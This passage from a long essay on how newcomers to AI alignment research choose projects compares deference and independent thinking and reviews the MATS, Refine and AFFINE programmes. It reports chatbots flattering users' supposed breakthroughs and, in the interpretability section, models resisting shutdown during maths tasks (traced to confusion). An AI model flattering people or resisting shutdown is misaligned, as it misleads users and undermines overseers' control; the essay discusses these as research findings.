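Some critics think measurable failures were never the main difficulty. In a 2025 discussion of his advice, Benson-Tilsen said it barely makes sense to call current alignment research "alignment research", though he thought some of it was good. Another participant said that, as far as he knew, nobody at Anthropic had a theory that would justify great confidence that its techniques will work on future models. The August study tested somewhat larger models, but not much more capable ones.

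So Wentworth and Hubinger were both partly right. A newcomer with the idea in 2022 had only a topic, and that year's models couldn't have done what the agents did. The researchers in 2026, working in Anthropic's fellowship with the company's models, still had to choose the failures, check the benchmarks by hand and write rules against cheating. But a newcomer who accepted in 2022 that the idea was bad might have avoided an area that produced results four years later.

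### Rejecting objections too early

Some newcomers make the opposite mistake and dismiss objections to their idea before understanding them. In the comments on Wentworth's post, the reader moridinamael worried that researchers abandon ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea is. Wentworth replied that surprises are certain in a new domain, so a plan that any surprise can defeat will fail. He also thought people often say "we just don't know" despite plenty of evidence from similar cases, because that evidence is harder to present than an experiment.

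Quintin Pope answered that it is very hard to reason correctly without experiments, and that the reasons people give for dismissing ideas are often wrong. As an extreme example, he said nobody had clearly explained to him by what mechanism rewarding an AI for making him smile was bound to fail, though he agreed that it was a terrible idea and would probably fail. Wentworth thought this hardly mattered in practice. He argued that nobody can prove such things in a field without agreed methods, and that most people should ignore ideas that look unlikely to work, while one or two keep exploring them so that the field doesn't rely on a single approach.

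Pope accepts the usual conclusion about smiles and names the step he finds missing in the argument, so his objection is not premature contrarianism. Ines would be a premature contrarian if she complained that alignment researchers were closed-minded about human approval but couldn't describe the vault problem. Asking what alignment even means, the easy question Benson-Tilsen warned about, wouldn't help her either. She could first restate the objection to the other fellow in words he accepts, as Nanda does with researchers' views, and then say which step she doubts. Newcomers sometimes win arguments of this kind.

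### Breakthroughs written with chatbots

In 2025, LessWrong faced a wave of people who believed they had made a discovery with a chatbot's help. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, written that July at the request of Raemon, who helps run the forum, addresses some of them. They typically believed they had found a "novel paradigm" for AI alignment in conversation with the chatbot, often involving evolution or recursion. Some chatbots had recommended posting it on LessWrong.

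The post explains that developers train chatbots partly on what people rate highly, and that models are very good at inferring from small clues what a user would like. If someone writes as a serious researcher on the edge of a discovery, the model will reply like an assistant in a film about that discovery, with enthusiasm unrelated to the quality of the idea. This is the failure the other fellow described in Ines's first proposal, training on human approval, and here the user is the person being fooled. Telling the chatbot to be "brutally honest" doesn't fix this, because a model that criticizes every idea is as uninformative as one that praises every idea.

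*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, published by eggsyntax in September 2025, proposes a three-step check. The person first shows the work to a different model, with memory turned off and without saying whose work it is, and decides beforehand how much weight to give the answer. They shouldn't take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably talk them out of accepting it. Next they state a falsifiable hypothesis, write down what it predicts, and run the experiment. After that, they publish a short account and ask for criticism. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that much good science doesn't start with a hypothesis. He would ask instead whether the person knows the current state of the field well enough to advance it.

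The forum's moderators use a simpler test. Their page of rejected posts includes the reasons "LLM sycophancy trap" and "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work". This rule considers how someone wrote a post, whereas eggsyntax argues that an idea is valid or invalid whatever its origin. But if one in a hundred such posts contained something valuable and each took half an hour to assess, a moderator would spend 50 hours assessing posts for each valuable one. The rule also burdens some people who write in a second language. The July post advises them that broken English puts readers off less than a chatbot's style does.

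Neither post counts these cases, so it is unclear how common they are among people trying to enter alignment research. The July post also claims that language models stop being reliable as soon as someone tries anything original. The August 2026 study weakens that claim, since its agents found methods that worked. But a separate evaluator gave them a score after every attempt, while a person alone with a chatbot gets only its opinion. Ines can use a chatbot to develop an idea if she decides in advance which result would count against it, then runs the experiment and looks at the data herself.

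## What happens when newcomers follow others

All of Ines's own proposals failed, so she went back to her mentor's probe. Beginners in most sciences work on somebody else's idea, and there is nothing wrong with that. The risk is shallow deference, which means learning the vocabulary without the reasons. Hyvärinen noticed that she had done this, but Ines could do it for months without realising, because her experiments work and her colleagues agree with her.

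### Signs that the reasons are missing

Newcomers who follow others can treat somebody's model of the problem as a fact. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022) gives the example of inner and outer alignment. Outer alignment means training a system on an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment means getting the system to pursue that objective. New researchers hear that the problem has these two halves, or that the inner half matters most, and start working on them without realising that the split is only one way to describe the problem.

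Suppose a chatbot learns to flatter its users. The people who rated its answers liked flattery, so the objective was wrong, which is an outer failure. But the chatbot may also flatter people in situations where no rater would have rewarded it, which looks like an inner failure. A newcomer who takes the distinction between outer and inner failures as a fact will want to know which kind this is, while one who takes it as a model can notice that it isn't helping and look at which answers the raters rewarded.

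Another sign is that she has forgotten that she chose her project because it was available. Ines does interpretability because an interpretability researcher offered her a place, which was a sensible reason, since mentors are scarce. It becomes a problem if she tells applicants a year later that she chose it for its theory of impact, as Benson-Tilsen used to do with decision theory. *7 traps* warns that people who take on a senior researcher's agenda without knowing how it would help also do worse research, because they don't know what a solution has to achieve. Ines could have spent a month reducing her probe's false alarms before learning that they hardly matter to her mentor, who wants to audit one model at a time.

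The easiest sign to check is whether Ines can name a result that would change her plan. *7 traps* describes people who spend months improving their machine learning skills without knowing which problem they want them for, how long to continue, or what evidence should make them stop. Ines could say, for example, that she would give up on her probe if, after being trained on false statements, it missed most of the lies a model tells when it has a reason to lie. Saying she would stop "if it turned out not to be useful" is too vague.

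One reader of *7 traps* doubted that newcomers need to keep the final goal in view. The reader argued that past innovations often came from people with years of broad training, in fragmented fields where perhaps nobody was thinking about a very distant goal, and that advice against "proxy goals" might only produce people who resemble the researchers the field already admires. This is a good objection to requiring an account of how every project helps save humanity. But Ines should still know what would count against her project, because even a chemist in a fragmented field can usually say what would count against hers.

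Another reader pointed out that people who come to alignment after a career in another field are less likely to defer in these ways. They may instead believe that alignment would advance five times as fast if everyone understood their old field.

### Popularity as evidence

A newcomer who can't judge an agenda may go by how many people work on it. Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) argues that this is a bad guide. He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

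He thinks selection explains most of this. One imaginary graduate spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem from the vault story, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Another works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges them, and gets small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. Every six months, 80% of those on easy problems get enough results to continue, compared with 30% of those on hard ones. After a year, 32 people remain on easy problems and four or five on hard ones. Nearly 90% of the remaining researchers now work on easy problems, although the newcomers showed no preference for them. Somebody who joins at that point and follows the majority will choose an easy problem because more people working on those got results in time to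 stay, not because anyone judged those problems more important.

Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could still be the right ones. The same filter would operate either way, so Ines mostly learns from an agenda's popularity that the people working on it get results they can show to others.

He tells a similar story about AI companies. A company head who wants to build advanced AI quickly hears two respected safety thinkers. One believes that a company can't race ahead safely, while the other's view can be loosely read as allowing it. The company adopts the second view, and the version that spreads among its staff is more favourable to racing than the thinker's own. An employee who defers to the official view may think she is deferring to the thinker.

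Wentworth also thinks that newcomers flinch when they see a hard problem and no way to start on it, then find reasons to work on something easier. This part of his argument is more speculative. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader doubted this because people in the field win respect by describing new difficulties. Another reader, who had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work with easily visible results, though that is one person's impression of other people's motives.

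The essay assumes its main claim and links to earlier arguments for it. A critical reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, and that the essay is mostly a complaint that other researchers' taste differs from his. Another commenter noted that theorists often disagree about which parts of alignment are the hard ones, so a person who refuses to give up on a hard problem may be stuck on an irrelevant one. The commenter guessed that this had historically done as much damage as streetlighting. Wentworth offers no measurements that could settle the matter.

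### The rush into interpretability

Wiblin reported in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers neural networks, had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. It suited beginners, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called it probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models in academia, gave less flattering reasons for its growth in a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes: students needed advisers, funders needed grantees, and there was free pizza.

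Newcomers rushed into interpretability at MATS in winter 2023–24. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that the programme had 63 fellows and mentors representing ten agendas, yet 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability.

That figure doesn't show how many fellows were deferring, since some may have compared agendas and preferred this one. But MATS's selection process allowed a good deal of deference. The organisers chose mentors first, partly by asking what trusted experts thought of each mentor's agenda, and then let the mentors choose fellows. Nanda took 30 people into a month of training and kept ten, about one in six of the cohort. If the organisers relied on experts and the fellows relied on their mentors, the 52% may reflect the judgment of rather few people. The organisers worried that a programme with about 60 fellows could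 unintentionally steer a field of about 500 technical researchers, and they planned to reduce interpretability's share.

In August 2023, before the fellows started, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) criticized the usual reasons for doing interpretability research and gave figures to argue that too many junior researchers were choosing it. Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the main argument. He replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. But he agreed that, on those figures, people were probably overweighting it.

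Other critics objected to whom the newcomers were following. Dan Hendrycks, who called the surge misguided, attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. According to Transformer, academic language researchers complained that the trainees hardly engaged with mainstream academic venues and so tended to reinvent existing methods. A newcomer who defers only to her mentor's circle can easily do this, because she reads what they read.

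Then Nanda, one of the agenda's founders, gave up on complete reverse-engineering. In July 2025 he told Wiblin that he used to see interpretability as a low chance of an incredibly big deal and now saw it as a high chance of a medium one. He also thought the agenda was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, although it still needed people.

His team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* late that year. Over the previous year, the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal, and starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning. The team still allows projects driven by curiosity, but recommends limiting their time and checking their findings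 with a proxy task.

Nanda described a case that helps explain the change. Some models had resisted being shut down while working on a set of maths problems, and he worried that this might be real self-preservation. A colleague read the models' reasoning and found that they were confused, because they had been told to finish the problems and shutting down would prevent that. When the team told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero. The team ended the project without using any advanced interpretability tools. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model knows that it is being tested. In that work, simple steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction, had worked better than more complex methods.

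### What the apprentices lost and kept

A fellow might have joined an interpretability project in the winter of 2023 because her mentor believed in complete reverse-engineering. By the end of 2025 she would have lost that theory of impact, and perhaps a year of work on tools that had disappointed their makers. She would still have been able to run controlled experiments on a model, which the shutdown case required. One technique she would have learned is activation patching. To find where a model stores an athlete's sport, a researcher asks it about Babe Ruth but makes one part of it behave as if the question were about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes to basketball, that part probably holds the fact.

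A newcomer who follows others may also keep conclusions that later work has weakened. Nanda's example is a well-known paper in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome. The edit seemed to have changed the model's belief, but it had probably added a very strong new record without deleting the old one. If someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer Rome. Nanda still thinks the paper was good and revealed something real about how models represent the world. A newcomer who had learned only that researchers can edit a model's knowledge would not know which part of the result had held up, and might trust the same kind of method to remove dangerous knowledge when it may only suppress it.

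How much the fellow lost therefore depended on how she had deferred. If she knew that her mentor wanted a complete explanation because a partial one could miss deception, she could have watched for signs that a complete explanation was unachievable. A fellow who worked beside a mentor like Nanda would probably also have heard his doubts long before they appeared in a blog post.

The agenda has since split. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda, in which researchers use their existing skills to build monitoring and control tools quickly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that this gives them the worst of both approaches, because they do the extra work of looking inside the model but still have to beat methods that don't. It argues that work then survives because it scores well, whether or not it produces understanding,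 and urges researchers to commit to one aim or the other. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, defends the ambitious aim on the grounds that networks should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still working to understand. A newcomer in 2026 who wants to defer to interpretability researchers would have to decide which of them to believe.

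### Whether there is a consensus to follow

Deferring on a large question is easiest when experts agree. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found the field more divided than an outsider might think.

| Claim | Experts who leaned towards it | Experts who leaned against it |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will be much like today's language models | 7 | 4 |
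| A misaligned AI could well take over | 7 | 2 |
| AI will leap very quickly past human level once it can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Passing regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |

McLean warns against reading these numbers as a poll. He didn't cover every topic in every interview, so the nine people missing from the last row may have had no chance to comment. He chose people partly for diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate disagreement. However, nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so some disagreement would be missing. All the interviewees accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He also asked them to answer from their own models without deferring to others, so their all-things-considered views would probably have been closer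 together.

Even the six who voted for interpretability, the most popular answer, did not all see it the same way. Nanda called it "big if true", while Evan Hubinger thought it was essential because he saw no other reliable way to rule out deception. Two years later, Nanda said that people shouldn't expect any method, including interpretability, to give that kind of confidence. If Ines had followed the majority, she would have been told what to work on without the reasons, as Bob was when Alice told him to work on robustness. She wouldn't have known that Nanda's later view weakened Hubinger's reason much more than Nanda's own.

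Four of the 17 people interviewed complained that people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves. Ole Jorgensen, one of the interviewees, suspected that many were deferring without realising it, and Alex Turner described "hero worship" of a few leaders. If those leaders are wrong, the people who rely on them will be wrong too. But a few interviewees disagreed with the purpose of the interviews, because they thought people in the field already spent too much time on theories of impact.

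Larger surveys don't offer a firmer consensus. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues and found that they disagreed a lot about when AI would match people. Their answers also depended heavily on whether they were asked about machines that could do every task or about the full automation of jobs. The combined forecasts were between one and five decades earlier than those in a similar survey fourteen months before. Somebody who had planned a career around the previous forecast would have had to revise that plan just over a year later. The survey covered AI researchers in general, though, so it is weak evidence of how much alignment researchers agree.

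Alignment newcomers often defer to others on timelines, meaning estimates of when very capable AI will arrive. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* collected typical ways people admit this, including one from a person who had no independent view and didn't know whom to defer to. It also asked readers whom they relied on most, second most and third most. Ninety-one users of two online forums answered in October 2022, and the organisers published the results in March 2023.

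The respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers thought Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky held highly correlated views because they relied on similar assumptions and arguments, so they also counted the three as one group. As in the pooling example, averaging their views would help much less than averaging the views of three independent people.

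The survey is four years old and sampled a small group of volunteers. The answer "myself" is also doubtful. Two commenters suspected it was popular partly because people in these circles admire independent views. The organisers said they couldn't define how closely a person must examine an argument before the view counts as her own. Some of the less famous people on the list may have been deferring to Cotra too.

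### The case for following someone

Following a mentor can still be worthwhile. A beginner can't learn how to design a good experiment from a list of the field's disagreements, and the records of scientific careers suggest that people learn much of this skill from those they work with. When MATS asked its winter fellows what had helped them most, 38% chose mentorship.

Too little deference can also harm the field. If newcomers learn mainly from one another, they pass on the same mistakes, and readers have to search through many confident but naive opinions to find the useful ones. The remedies for naive opinions and excessive deference conflict. Programmes can reduce naive opinions by having newcomers absorb experienced researchers' models, but if everyone does that and nobody examines the models, the field gets stuck in its current approaches. Which danger is greater depends on how much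 the field has learned. If alignment research is making any progress, the number of people worth learning from should be growing, and newcomers should defer more than they did ten years ago, at least at the start. If Benson-Tilsen is right that nobody is close to a solution, newcomers have less to gain from deferring, though they could still learn how to test a claim.

In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a physics doctoral student wrote that they believed AI was going to kill everyone and wanted to help, but had no research ideas of their own. Their only lead was to apply to MATS, which sounded to them like a way to end up doing streetlight research. One reader advised taking the place and openly relying on other people's judgment. The student could try something that a fair number of apparent experts thought worthwhile, learn one subfield deeply, and pick up a shallow understanding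 of a dozen more from the other fellows. Another reader recommended avoiding the field's influence at first and studying it later as if it were a society of aliens.

Somebody else added that the student could drop the work afterwards if it proved useless. Another person objected that a fellowship uses up motivation, and that the social pressure to do streetlight research would last beyond the programme. Benson-Tilsen thought the student would do better with $30,000 a year to think about the problem alone than with a fellowship that led straight to the next grant application. Few people can get that money, and many who could would spend the year rediscovering other people's first ideas. Before the fellowship starts, the student can reduce the risk of staying too long by listing the results that would be a reason to leave and giving the list to a friend in physics.

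## Training programmes compared

Some training programmes are built around mentorship and others around independent thinking. The organisers of three have published accounts of how they went. MATS pairs newcomers with mentors and tries to add some breadth. Refine, which the AI safety company Conjecture ran in 2022, looked for people who would start their own research agendas. AFFINE gave thirty people a month in 2026 to think about the foundations of alignment, with no output expected.

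### Apprenticeship with added breadth

MATS's organisers select for and try to develop three qualities, which Rocket and colleagues call depth, breadth and taste. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field, with enough technical ability to do new research in it. Breadth is familiarity with the alignment field's organisations and agendas, plus a stock of useful ideas from other subjects. Taste is judgement about research, which for MATS includes knowing when to give up on a line of work.

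Most of the depth comes from the mentor. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, twice what Ines gets. Mentors most often shaped a fellow's project without assigning it, though some gave out topics or a list to choose from. One fellow thought her mentor's distance was great for intellectual freedom but would still have liked the mentor to be more involved.

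To give fellows breadth, MATS had previously used Alignment 201, a course designed for remote students with varied backgrounds and limited time. In winter 2023–24 the organisers replaced it with seven weekly discussions, each on a question that affects which research looks worthwhile, such as how hard alignment is or what AI companies are doing. This was a short version of the survey of the field that some people recommend doing before anything else. The median fellow went to four of the seven discussions, and 51% would have preferred fewer. One found them basic. Another wanted more of them at the start, because sparing half a day for the reading and discussion got much harder as deadlines approached. The organisers decided to make the discussions voluntary and hold more of them early.

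So people are less likely to value a survey of the field once they have begun a project. But these fellows had chosen a mentor before the discussions started, and MATS looks for people who already know about as much as an introductory course teaches. Ines can't tell from their complaints whether a survey would have helped her before she joined an agenda.

### "Download but don't defer"

In 2023 critics complained that programmes like MATS were growing the field too fast and filling it with people whose views were naive or overly deferential. MATS replied that it tells fellows to "download but don't defer" when they learn how a mentor thinks. For example, a fellow follows this advice if she can predict what her mentor will say about a new probe but still judges for herself how likely he is to be right.

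MATS's organisers described several arrangements meant to encourage this:

- Fellows spend far more time with one another than with their mentors. They generally share an office with people who have the same mentor, but the organisers try to mix the groups in housing and discussions.
- The seminar speakers include people who disagree with one another about alignment.
- Fellows can change mentors if their interests diverge, and several had done so.
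- A month into the in-person programme, each fellow had to submit a research plan that set out the danger they were working on, their theory of impact and a schedule.

By winter 2023–24, MATS had also given most fellows a research manager, a staff member who meets them regularly to discuss their progress. Fellows are sometimes reluctant to tell a mentor about problems, because the mentor helps decide whether they can stay on. One fellow said her manager gave her space to question what she was working on and where it was going. These meetings were not fully private, though. In the pilot, the manager turned fellows' answers into weekly reports for the mentor, and one mentor liked having a way to catch anything his fellow didn't tell him directly.

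These all describe what MATS does, and it is hard to find out whether fellows defer less as a result. The research plans are the best place to look, because in winter 2023–24 the theory of impact was worth 40 of the 100 points and the danger it addresses another 20. Former fellows marked the plans, and the median score was 76. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of three later cohorts, found little correlation between plan scores and mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The rank correlation (1 if two lists put people in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.23 in winter 2024–25, 0.11 in summer 2025 and 0.06 in winter 2026. The correlation with later publications was about zero in every cohort, although the winter 2026 fellows had finished only weeks earlier, with little time to publish.

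The marking may be noisy. But if the scores do measure how well fellows can explain why their work matters, mentors were rating something else, and they rate a fellow only a little lower for taking their theory of impact on trust. A high score wouldn't prove that a fellow had her own view either. The first paragraph of Ines's case for interpretability was almost entirely her mentor's, and a marker might still have liked it.

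### What fellows gained

Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 fellows to rate themselves out of 10 at the start and the end of the programme. For research taste, 1 meant needing significant guidance on direction, 8 meant typically being able to find and pursue fruitful directions alone, and 10 meant being ready to lead a team. Mentors rated the fellows on the same qualities halfway through.

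| Quality | Average gain, rated by fellows | Average score from mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Breadth | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Research taste | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of impact | +1.25 | 7.0 |

Fellows reported the largest gain in breadth, even though many of them wanted fewer discussions. They may have gained it from one another, since half of those who didn't choose mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS chose the other fellows. They reported the smallest gain in theory of impact, which is the closest of the four to having one's own view of the larger questions. However, the differences between these gains are small, and self-ratings can overstate or understate progress. Some fellows' scores fell, and the organisers suspected that these fellows had realised how little they knew at the start. Someone who rates her breadth 5 when she has heard of three agendas may rate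 it 5 again after learning about a dozen.

The mentors' scores can't show whether an apprentice has acquired taste or only technical skill, because a mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to mark her up on everything. In an unsigned analysis of later cohorts, MATS (2026) found that one overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The mentors' forecasts in winter 2023–24 separate taste from skill a little better. They thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a new safety research organisation.

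### Where alumni went

Most former MATS fellows stay in the field. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, including 29% independently. The 72 respondents were 46% of the people from its first four programmes. In 2025 MATS reported that 80% of those who had finished before that year were working on AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded start-ups in the area that were still active. The latest figure, from MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, is 75% of 631 participants since late 2021. The share hasn't necessarily fallen, since the new figure may include recent fellows who are still looking for work or have gone back to a degree.

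Alumni credit only part of this to what they learned. When MATS surveyed 123 of them in the third quarter of 2025, 32 said the programme had given them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Employers may therefore have hired some of them partly because MATS had already picked them. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer.

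MATS says its fellows have helped develop about a dozen new agendas, which would suggest that apprentices can do more than extend a mentor's work. Jesse Hoogland worked under Evan Hubinger on deceptive AI, became interested in how models change during training, and helped organise the conferences that led to the developmental interpretability agenda. Thomas Larsen, who trained under John Wentworth, says that he had no inside view on which parts of alignment were important before MATS, and that the programme gave him a much deeper view of the problem. MATS chose these stories for a page aimed at applicants. "Helped develop" is also a broad phrase, since one of the listed agendas came out of a paper on which Hubinger, the mentor, was a lead author. Another is sparse autoencoders, which Nanda now partly regards as a fad.

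### Refine and the search for new agendas

Refine's organiser wanted more people like Wentworth, Hubinger and Paul Christiano, who each have a very distinct agenda. He looked for "relentlessly resourceful" people who thought differently from most of the alignment community. MATS matches each fellow with a mentor, whose agenda the fellow works on. Refine's five participants instead developed their own ideas, while the organiser discussed his theories of alignment with them and commented on their work.

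Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* scores the programme's result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though not ones radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in building up the field, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly. The organiser decided not to run a second cohort.

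He blamed himself for not pursuing the programme's goal hard enough, and named three mistakes. First, he had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, so linguists or sociologists were unlikely to apply. Second, he had not insisted on every trait that independent researchers need, such as generating their own ideas and coping with the emotional and financial strain of working alone. Most participants did well on these traits overall, but all five needed to improve on at least one. Third, he had spent the sessions on his own theories and on feedback, when participants should have begun with a broad survey of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in models of alignment. He had concluded that people who are meant to depart from existing agendas need to know them first, and this last change would have made Refine somewhat more like a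 taught course.

Refine's participants also published about 25 posts on a forum for alignment research. Several established researchers told the organiser that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though he notes that some were already working in alignment and that he heard criticism too. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

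Someone who discussed the programme with the organiser thought his measure was a bit harsh, because very few people would find a genuinely new direction even if he had done everything right. They expected the most common kind of success to be a variation on an existing approach. Another person suggested asking established thinkers whether participants seemed well on the way to a new direction, for example because they could generate ideas and discard bad ones. They agreed that Refine had been too short. Wentworth's guess that most newcomers need about five years to reach plausibly useful work is consistent with this.

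The arithmetic also supports the critics. If a programme like Refine had a 10% success rate, which would be remarkable, a group of five participants would still produce no successes 59% of the time. Even with a 45% success rate, this would happen about one time in twenty. Finding no successes among five participants therefore rules out very little, and people have put a surprising amount of weight on it.

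Besides doubting the measure, the organiser had come to suspect that creating new researchers with new agendas was the wrong goal, because it left the next generation to work out what would solve alignment. He thought training such researchers might be the best option for someone with no plan of their own, but he had a plan and went back to it.

### A month without output targets

AFFINE's organisers think the field lacks the basic concepts it needs, and that training programmes make this worse. They say newcomers who must show results within months can do so reliably only by accepting someone else's framing of the problem too early. Money and status then go to whoever produced something visible. Wentworth makes nearly the same complaint about the field as a whole.

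Results from MATS give this some support. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, more than named any other obstacle. In the previous summer's programme, more fellows had seen it as an obstacle afterwards than before. Rocket and colleagues thought the winter fellows had improved on the summer result by concentrating on a publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction. Wentworth, however, encouraged his trainees to change direction. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow from early 2026 thought that most people in the programme were working 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and more at weekends, which leaves little time to ask whether the project makes sense.

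AFFINE housed its thirty participants together for a month. Most had some background in science or mathematics, but their knowledge of alignment varied. Mentors gave talks and personal advice, including Richard Ngo, who took part despite his doubts about beginners doing conceptual research. But the organisers wanted participants to learn mainly from one another, because good mentors are scarce and because they thought following a mentor discourages the initiative people need to found new research. They built an app where anyone could list the topics they were able and willing to explain. For example, someone who hadn't understood a talk on geometric rationality could find a volunteer and book a session for the next day.

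Explaining ideas to other participants gives newcomers a reason to understand them properly, since someone who has only learned the vocabulary is likely to get stuck at the first follow-up question. It works less well when both people share a misconception. For example, a participant could explain lie-detecting probes clearly and confidently to another without either of them noticing that her model had only read false statements and never told a lie. A mentor who knew the area would probably notice.

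The organisers found it surprisingly hard to convince participants that nobody was judging their output. Participants tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted so that they could deliver it. The organisers eventually gave up on designing clever incentives and told participants outright that they were there to do ambitious theoretical work, not experiments or anything they could make significant headway on in a month, and that they only had to look in the right sort of direction.

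That seems to have relaxed people, but it also told them what the organisers admired, so someone eager to please could spend the month trying to seem profound. A participant who leaves convinced that the field's foundations are missing, and that most current research avoids the hard part, may have absorbed that from the organisers, just as a MATS fellow absorbs interpretability from Nanda. AFFINE removed the pressure to produce something and put nobody under a single mentor, but its organisers still had their own view of alignment.

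The organisers say they can't measure whether participants thought more freely, and they tell readers not to take their survey numbers too seriously. A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, on their long-term productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in touch with about seven other participants.

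Some participants in the theory seminar wanted to work in governance or public communication, which the organisers first saw as a flaw. These participants later reported that the seminar had been much more useful to them than events about governance. This fits Nanda's view that people outside research need to understand the arguments well enough to answer an unfamiliar question. A month of being asked such questions over dinner is probably good practice.

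The organisers plan fewer scheduled activities for the next seminar. They also plan to add a curriculum that starts with the hard problems, exercises such as the builder and breaker game, and a mentor each participant can ask for open-ended guidance. Refine's organiser wished he had added some teaching and mentoring too.

### Comparing the results

| Programme | Who took part | Duration | Freedom | Main measure | Result |
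|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 fellows, mostly chosen by mentors | Ten weeks, with a possible four-month extension | Project usually shaped by the mentor | Self-ratings, mentors' ratings, later careers | Gains of 1.25 to 1.93 points out of 10 |
| MATS's strategy discussions, same winter | The same fellows | Seven weekly sessions | Set topics and readings, with the option to skip | Attendance and a survey | Median of four sessions attended, and 51% wanted fewer |
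| Refine, 2022 | Five people, chosen for unusual thinking | One cohort | Own ideas, with feedback | New and radically different agendas | None of five |
| AFFINE, 2026 | Thirty people, mostly with a technical background | One month | No output required | Survey a month later | 9.1 out of 10 for recommending it |

The table doesn't establish that apprenticeship works better, or even that Refine did worse, because Refine is the only programme in it that set itself a target it could clearly miss. If its organiser had used MATS's usual measure, the share of participants who go on to work in the field, he could have reported 80%, the figure MATS gave for its own alumni in 2025. Two of his five participants were doing their own research, one was developing an idea and one was doing field-building. He would have been counting people only weeks after the programme, some of whom had worked in alignment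 before it, but readers could not have learned this from the percentage.

MATS would look much worse by Refine's measure. If its fellows have helped develop 12 new agendas, that is about one for every 53 participants, and few of the 12 would count as radically different from earlier work. At that rate, a group of five would produce a new agenda less than 10% of the time, so these figures give no reason to think that either MATS or Refine is better than the other at producing new agendas. An AFFINE participant who spends the next two years on a foundational question and publishes nothing might be AFFINE's greatest success, but would be a failure by most of the measures MATS reports.

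Satisfaction scores don't distinguish the programmes. MATS's winter fellows gave it 9.2 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, AFFINE's participants gave it 9.1, and everyone at Refine would highly recommend it. People tend to be glad they spent weeks living and working with clever, friendly people on something they care about, whether or not anybody told them what to work on.

The programmes also admitted different people. MATS's mentors choose fellows who can help with their research, and such people are likely to do well at research anyway. At the start of the winter programme, 24% of fellows said that without MATS they would have been doing alignment research alone, and 13% said they would have been doing it with another mentor. Nobody knows how many of the remaining fellows would have been in the field a year later. If a third would have, more than half of the cohort would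 have been there without MATS, and the 75% or 80% would greatly overstate the programme's effect.

Nobody has followed the participants for long enough to judge the programmes' lasting effects. The organisers assessed Refine within weeks and AFFINE after a month. MATS has alumni from several years back, but most of its larger cohorts are recent. In its 2025 survey, seven of the ten respondents from the winter 2024–25 cohort had published something since, compared with six of the 15 from the following summer. Among scientists, the students of future prizewinners were cited less than their peers for about ten years, and then more. If the benefits of independence take as long to appear in alignment, nobody could usefully judge AFFINE before the 2030s.

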